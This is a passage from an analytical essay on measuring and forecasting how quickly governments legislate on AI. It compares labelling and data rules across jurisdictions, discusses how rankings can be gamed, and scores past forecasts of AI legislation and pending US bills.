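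China's score for responsiveness depends on which labelling rule is counted. Regulators issued the one counted here on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, and it took effect in January 2023. It was mainly a response to earlier technology for generating text, voices and faces, although its wording covers chatbots. Regulators finalised detailed labelling measures in March 2025, and these took effect that September. A coder who thinks only the later measures settled the matter would record a lag of 33 months, and China's score would drop to three of four in the columns that count existing law and one of two in the others.

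A rule made quickly is not necessarily a good one. China's 2023 measures that deal with training data, for example, also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

The American entries omit state laws. By the end of 2024, states had passed 36 laws on AI-made intimate images, according to figures from the campaign group Public Citizen reproduced by Stanford HAI. California also passed an AI Transparency Act in 2024, which requires large providers to disclose that content is AI-generated. Scoring each state separately would show much of the American response that the federal score leaves out.

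Four responses are far too few for a ranking. The example also breaks the rule about writing the list first, since each response on it had already been adopted by at least one of the three jurisdictions. A proper list would include responses that none has adopted, because otherwise the measure can't show that every jurisdiction was slow.

### Where such a measure could go wrong

Non-binding rules make responsiveness harder to measure. Sixteen of Schwab and colleagues' 20 jurisdictions have at least one provision on assessing systemic risks, but only four have put one in binding law. Counting guidance would therefore give four times as many responses as counting only binding law. Singapore issued a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026, well before most governments had anything on the subject. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance and public disclosure and has no penalties for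 companies.

An index that leaves out guidance would be unfair to governments whose companies tend to follow it, but giving guidance the same weight as binding law would credit governments for documents that companies can ignore without legal penalty. Researchers should publish one share that includes guidance and another that counts only binding law. The binding share seems the better main figure, since governments can easily issue guidance in a hurry.

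Existing law is harder to code than it looks in the table, because somebody has to decide whether an old rule covers the new problem, and governments have an incentive to say that it does. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that general duties on risk, human oversight or cybersecurity can cover AI agents even if no rule mentions them. That is true, but such duties may not be applied to agents in practice. The coder could require evidence that a court or regulator had applied the old law to the new technology, as Italy's data protection authority did with OpenAI, and record how strong that evidence is.

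The date a rule starts to apply does not show whether it is enforced. If the Global Index is right that nearly half of active frameworks show no evidence of implementation, many responses that count as timely will have changed little. Some of these frameworks may have been implemented without published evidence, but Schwab and colleagues found a similar weakness in the rules themselves. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the 20 jurisdictions they studied has the power to act on what it finds, and fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority. Adding a column for the first recorded enforcement would show which responses had reached that stage.

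The choice of events can decide the ranking. ChatGPT and the Swift images both concern American companies and American news, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Baidu, a Chinese company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after China's rules on generative AI took effect. Counted from that date, the Chinese lag on training data is slightly negative. The table shows nine months because it counts from an American event.

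Researchers could reduce this problem by selecting events from a public database using a fixed threshold. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which includes death, serious harm to health and serious violations of human rights, would be a reasonable threshold. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Such databases depend on what gets reported, so they probably miss most incidents in countries with a weak press or in languages that their editors don't read. Sampling randomly within each region would help a little.

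Finally, governments may start to focus on raising their scores. Simple counts are the easiest to manipulate, since a legislature can split one AI law into five. The World Bank's Doing Business project, which ranked up to 190 economies on rules such as those for starting a company, getting credit and paying taxes, had the same problem despite its much more elaborate method. India's government aimed for the top 50, and the country climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The Indian data covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those two cities could raise the whole country's rank. Many of the reforms were real, which is the best argument for publishing rankings.

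The World Bank closed Doing Business in September 2021 because of internal interference. In 2020 the Bank had found that staff altered data improperly, and its review concluded that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th as published. WilmerHale, the law firm the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that senior managers had pressed staff to improve China's position while the Bank was seeking its members' support for more capital. The Bank's chief executive during that period rejected the findings about her role.

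Canadian and British government bodies helped fund the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores both countries. Nothing suggests that they influenced the results, but after the improper changes to Doing Business scores, an index should publish the legal source for every score so that outsiders can catch such changes.

A measure of responsiveness would need safeguards against gaming. Governments could pass a token law to meet the 12-month deadline, so the coder should require a minimum quality, such as a 3 on Prabhakar and colleagues' scale, which means a concrete but incomplete provision. They could also enact a law on time and then postpone its duties, as the EU did with high-risk AI, so the count should stop when a duty applies, not when the legislature votes. Researchers could also draw the events at random only after the period had ended, so that governments could not know in advance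 which responses would count.

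## Can past lags forecast the response to AI?

The share of timely responses to ChatGPT or the Swift images measures what governments have already done. People who complain about slow law often want to know what governments will do next, such as whether Congress will regulate the most advanced AI models before the end of 2027.

Researchers have measured how long law took to respond to earlier technologies. Those lags would show roughly how long AI law will take if AI resembles the earlier technologies in whatever made the response quick or slow, and if the response researchers measured is also the one that matters for AI.

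### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters call the past frequency of an outcome its base rate, and the set of cases used to calculate it the reference class. The table adds the lags for five older technologies to the date of ChatGPT's release.

| Reference class | Lag in years | Same lag counted from November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's ban on reproductive cloning, from Dolly | 4.8 | 2027 |
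| Britain's IVF statute, from the first IVF birth | 12 | 2034 |
| EU rules for gene-edited plants, from CRISPR | 14 | 2036 |
| Median first data protection law, from the web | 23 | 2045 |
| American workmen's compensation, from Ogburn's start date | about 50 | about 2072 |

The forecast depends almost entirely on which earlier technology the forecaster thinks AI resembles, and several comparisons are plausible. AI has alarmed people, as cloning did, and businesses and customers already depend on it, as patients depended on IVF. The lags are also uncertain. Britain's lag on cloning could be anywhere from minus six to plus six years.

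Most of these lags are also measured to the first statute on the subject, which may not be the response people are waiting for. The Take It Down Act became American law 30 months after ChatGPT's release, but it puts no duties on AI model developers. A forecast of the "first federal AI statute" could therefore have been right about 2025 without predicting when Congress would regulate advanced models.

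Hazard rates avoid part of this problem, because they track the spread of one kind of law under one definition.

### Projecting the cybercrime counts

The Council of Europe's cybercrime counts make it possible to test a forecast that somebody could have made in January 2018. In the previous five years, states without the treaty's offences had adopted them at 4.1% a year, and 100 states were left. If that rate had continued, the number left after *t* years would have been

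N(t) = 100 × e^(−0.041 × t)

The projection gives 121 states with the offences and 72 without them by the end of December 2025, 7.9 years later. The Council counted 134 states with them, which means 41 new adopters instead of the projected 28.

Simply adding 4.6 states a year, the average from 2013 to 2018, would have done better, giving 129. This method makes less sense in principle, because a straight line eventually passes the total of 193 states. It came close because the hazard rate rose while the pool of remaining states shrank, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

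Only 23 states adopted the offences in the first period, so chance could have changed the estimated rate a lot. Allowing for chance in both periods, the 95% range for December 2025 is about 108 to 134. The actual figure was at the upper edge of that range. A realistic range would be wider, because states copy one another and join treaties together.

Projecting each region separately makes the forecast worse, with a total of 118.

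| Region | Projected for December 2025 | Observed | In the treaty or invited, January 2018 | In the treaty or invited, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24 | 34 | 8 | 18 |
| Americas | 17 | 24 | 11 | 18 |
| Asia | 22 | 21 | 4 | 8 |
| Europe | 47 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Oceania | 7 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The regional projection fails because a region's speed in the first period poorly predicted its speed in the second. The Americas had been the slowest region, at 2.6% a year, but after 2018 the number of states there without the offences halved, from 22 to 11. The number also halved in Africa (40 to 20) and Europe (4 to 2).

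Outside support for reform probably explains part of the projection's error. The number of states that had taken part in the Council's cybercrime activities rose from 161 in January 2018 to 186 in December 2025. Most of that growth was in Africa, where the projection was furthest off. But 33 of the 35 states in the Americas had already taken part by 2018, so participation can't explain the rise there. Treaty membership fits better, since it grew most in Africa and the Americas, though that may be partly because governments that want to join pass the law first.

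Updating the projection in February 2020 with the 6.7% rate of the previous two years would have given 134, exactly the actual figure. The exact match was partly luck, since the rate came from 13 adoptions, but the update still improved the forecast far more than the regional detail did.

The same method gives a forecast for December 2030. If the 59 remaining states adopt at the recent rate of 6.6% a year, 151 states will have the offences largely in place by then. At the older rate of 4.1%, the total will be 145. A new UN convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025 and already has 74 signatories, could raise these numbers.

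### Forecasts of privacy law

In 2023 Greenleaf expected data protection laws to become ubiquitous, "probably within this decade", according to MLex. In the two years to March 2023, 17 countries passed their first such law. In the next two years, his count of countries with such laws rose by only ten, from 162 to 172.

His forecast is hard to judge because he did not say what share of countries would count as ubiquitous. If two-thirds is enough, the forecast was true when he made it, since UNCTAD had already found such laws in 71% of countries. If ubiquitous means every UN member, the forecast will almost certainly fail. In 2023, a region of nine Pacific island countries still had no privacy laws.

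In September 2020, the consultancy Gartner (2020) forecast that "modern privacy regulations" would cover 65% of the world's people by 2023, up from 10% in 2020. Gartner (2022) forecast 75% by the end of 2024. In *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs*, Apacible-Bernardo and Fischer later counted 137 countries with national privacy laws, covering 6.3 billion people or 79.3% of the world's population, and said this had surpassed Gartner's prediction.

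But they counted any national privacy law, while Gartner counted only "modern" ones in the style of the GDPR. By their count, 120 countries already had a law in 2017, three years before Gartner put coverage at 10%. The result also depends heavily on India, where the detailed rules followed the 2023 act only in 2025. Without India's 1.4 billion people, the covered share falls to about 62%, below Gartner's forecast. So Gartner was right if enactment is enough, but probably wrong if people had to be able to rely on the law by the end of 2024.

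### Forecasting questions about AI laws

Forecasting websites collect people's probability estimates for an event and later record whether it happened. A simple way to score a forecast is the squared error, (p − o)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

In January 2025, the 25 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* gave a 65% chance that one would pass before 2026. By August their estimate had fallen to 5%, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). A similar question on AI regulation, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, closed with a forecast of 1%, and no such law passed.

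An estimate that something will happen by a deadline falls as the deadline approaches, even if nobody changes their mind, because less time is left. But if the 65% had reflected a steady chance across the year, the estimate would still have been about a third in mid-August, so most of the fall to 5% was a change of opinion.

A crude base rate would have been more accurate than the crowd's January forecast. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for small samples, estimates the chance of an event that has happened *s* times in *n* years as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Congress had passed no such law in 2023 or 2024, so the rule gives 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, for 2025. The squared error of that estimate is 0.06, compared with 0.42 for the crowd.

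Forecasters also tried to predict the EU's progress on the AI Act. Forty people answered Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) by 25 May 2024, about a quarter of the site's average for older questions. Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) opened 13 days before its deadline. In *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked about the large models behind chatbots.

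| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI law before 2026, January 2025 forecast | 65% | No | 0.42 |
| The same, August 2025 forecast | 5% | No | 0.003 |
| RAND version, final forecast | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| European Parliament endorses its mandate before 16 June 2023 | 62% | Yes | 0.14 |
| EU publishes the AI Act before 25 May 2024, final forecast | 16% | No | 0.03 |
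| AI Act regulates foundation models, final forecast | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |

The low errors mostly come from late forecasts, made when the answer was almost known. *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021), a question opened in December 2021, follows the same pattern. The crowd's last estimate was 30 May 2024, nine days after the actual date, but most of the legislative process was over when that estimate was made. Testing whether people can foresee legal change requires forecasts from a year or two earlier.

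Several forecasts about the United States are still open. On 30 May 2026, traders on the betting market Polymarket put the chance of a federal AI safety bill becoming law by the end of the year at 13%, in a small market with about $99,000 traded (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*). Polymarket's 2025 version of the question had resolved "no" (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*). Also in May 2026, forecasters on Manifold gave 26% in *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which also counts executive orders, and these need no vote in Congress.

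Hazard rates make forecasts with different deadlines comparable. A probability *p* over *t* years implies a yearly rate of

h = −ln(1 − p) ÷ t

In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that the United States would require safety checks on AI models, by law, regulation or executive order, before 20 January 2029. That is a rate of about 13% a year. Manifold's 26% over the last seven months of 2026 is a rate of about 50% a year. The two questions and the people answering them differ slightly, but a gap this large suggests that expectations rose sharply between the two forecasts.

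Some published forecasts are impossible to score cleanly. The annual State of AI report predicted that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. According to State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, he issued an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws, and the Court has not ruled. State of AI calls its prediction "partially resolved", although the prediction is correct only if both events happen.

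Expert panels tend to be small. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, held a workshop on AI policy with about 20 forecasters and specialists. An average of five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned that the results had "low to moderate resilience".

### What is different about AI

The subject matter of AI regulation changes faster than that of cybercrime law did. The Council of Europe can still measure laws in 2025 against offences that negotiators defined in 2001, but the EU had to add a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act while legislators were still negotiating it. A projection of how many countries will have "an AI law" by 2035 assumes that the phrase will mean roughly what it means now.

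A single product can also change opinion. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in American debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April 2026. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. The shift fits the jump in implied hazard rates between August 2025 and May 2026, though other events in those nine months may have contributed.

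Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a few governments can regulate most of them. A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, an American bill, says it would apply only to developers that invest heavily in AI research. The share of 193 countries with an AI law therefore matters less than the share with a cybercrime law did, because a country without a cybercrime law could shelter criminals. It is more useful to forecast what Washington, Brussels and Beijing will do, but a rate from many countries is weak evidence about any one of them. The companies are also well placed to influence the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a bill Anthropic circulated among lawmakers could forestall stronger regulation later.

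International rivalry probably slows some kinds of law and speeds up others. According to Stanford HAI's timeline, an American executive order in January 2025 rescinded earlier AI directives to strengthen the country's AI dominance. In February, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had signed. Governments also want their own AI industries, and the number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 to 44 between 2018 and 2025. On the other hand, by 2024 countries in East Asia and the Pacific had adopted 77 measures requiring companies to keep data within the country, compared with three in North America.

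AI law also moves backwards. The January 2025 order removed rules that were less than two years old. In July 2025 the Senate struck out a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and in December the president tried to curb state laws by executive order instead. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, and South Africa withdrew its draft policy. A standard adoption curve assumes that nobody repeals, so it climbs towards 100%. If jurisdictions without a law adopt one at a yearly rate *a* and those with a law repeal it at a rate *r*, the share with a law settles at

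a ÷ (a + r)

With adoption at 7% a year and repeal at 2%, the share levels off at 78%. Researchers would need to record repeals to estimate the repeal rate *r*, but most datasets in this field record only adoptions.

### The American bills and forecasts of AI progress

In 2026, members of Congress drafted AI bills quickly but were slow to vote on them. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan announced a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026), and seven weeks later they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That same week, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on another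 AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
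- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

The SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months.

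Most of the SAFE AI Act would apply 18 months after it became law, which is not long for legislation. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply 12 months after it entered into force, and its high-risk duties were due to apply after 24. But even if the president had signed the SAFE AI Act in early December 2026, most of it would not have applied until June 2028. A later date is far more likely, because bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. For the main duties to apply by the end of 2028, the bill would have to become law by the end of June 2027.

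Some forecasters expect very capable AI before then. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On that forecast, there is roughly an even chance that such systems will arrive before the rules meant for them apply. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence in two to three years. If he is right, duties that start in late 2028 might take effect just in time. These forecasts are uncertain too, but both leave very little time to spare in the legal timetable.

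The executive branch is working to shorter deadlines. The SI Force, a White House body, has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If that counts as a new safety requirement, Manifold's question could resolve "yes" while Polymarket's resolves "no".

Parts of a single bill can also take effect at different times, leaving a period with less regulation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws immediately, while the federal system of private audits replacing them would have taken years to set up. If that version had passed, a dataset of enactment dates would have recorded a prompt American response even though legal coverage had fallen. None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws.

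### What a forecaster can still use

Past data are most useful for setting a range and for showing when a trend has changed. A 2018 forecast of 108 to 134 states with cybercrime offences would have been wide but not misleading. The February 2020 count then showed that the rate of adoption had risen. Regular counts make such corrections possible, so it is worth continuing them for AI even if the first projections are poor.

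Earlier stages of lawmaking can help predict later ones, but with uneven reliability. The Gambia was on Greenleaf's 2023 list of countries with a data protection bill, and its parliament passed one in 2025. In the Americas, 25 states had carried out or begun cybercrime reforms by 2013, and 24 had the offences largely in place by 2025. In Asia, 34 had carried out or begun reforms by 2013, but only 21 had the offences largely in place by 2025. Legislators' attention is a weaker predictor. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses on AI in US congressional hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025, but Congress passed no law on advanced models.

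Comparing jurisdictions requires less information, because the date of a shared trigger doesn't affect the difference between their lags. A measure of responsiveness could show that one government has repeatedly acted sooner than another on the same events. But the reversal between the Americas and the rest of the world after 2018 is a reason for caution in assuming that it will do so again.

Forecasting from past lags is harder to justify for a single legislature. Congress has passed no law regulating advanced AI models in the four years since ChatGPT's release. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 17% chance that it will pass one in the next year. Jeffreys' version, which is equally defensible and adds half an event instead of one, gives 10%. With so few years of data, the choice of formula affects the estimate nearly as much as the record does.

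Crisis laws also make forecasting difficult because they are rare but account for much of the fast lawmaking. Suppose a legislature has a 5% chance of acting in an ordinary year and a 50% chance in a crisis year, and each year has a 10% chance of a crisis. The average chance of acting is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5% a year. But a ten-year record has a 35% chance of containing no crisis (0.9¹⁰). A forecaster working from such a record would estimate about 5% a year, which is roughly half the true average and a tenth of the chance in a crisis year.

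Conditions for AI have changed enough since 2018, and even since August 2025, that past rates work better as a starting point for a forecast than as the forecast itself. A sensible forecaster would begin with the base rate, adjust it for pending bills, elections and recent incidents, and state the size of each adjustment.

### What a usable forecast states

A forecast that others can check needs an event, a jurisdiction, a date and a probability. Greenleaf's forecast gave a rough date but no threshold for the event. Gartner's gave a date and a percentage of the population, but no probability and no definition precise enough to determine how to count India.

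The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question is a better model. For it to resolve "yes", both chambers had to pass a bill that explicitly mentioned AI and created binding requirements, and the president had to sign it or Congress had to override his veto. Executive orders, research funding and general technology laws did not count. According to the question's background note, the Take It Down Act did not count either, because it covers the publication of content and does not regulate AI systems. Under looser wording, that Act might have turned the January 2025 forecast of 65% into a success.

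The forecast should also separate enactment from application, since postponements happen between the two. In an invented forecast for the SAFE AI Act, there is a 20% chance that Congress enacts it by 30 June 2027 and, if so, a 70% chance that legislators do not postpone its main duties. The chance that those duties apply by 31 December 2028 is then 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. Someone who disagrees can say which number they think is wrong, and by the end of 2028 everyone will know whether the duties applied.
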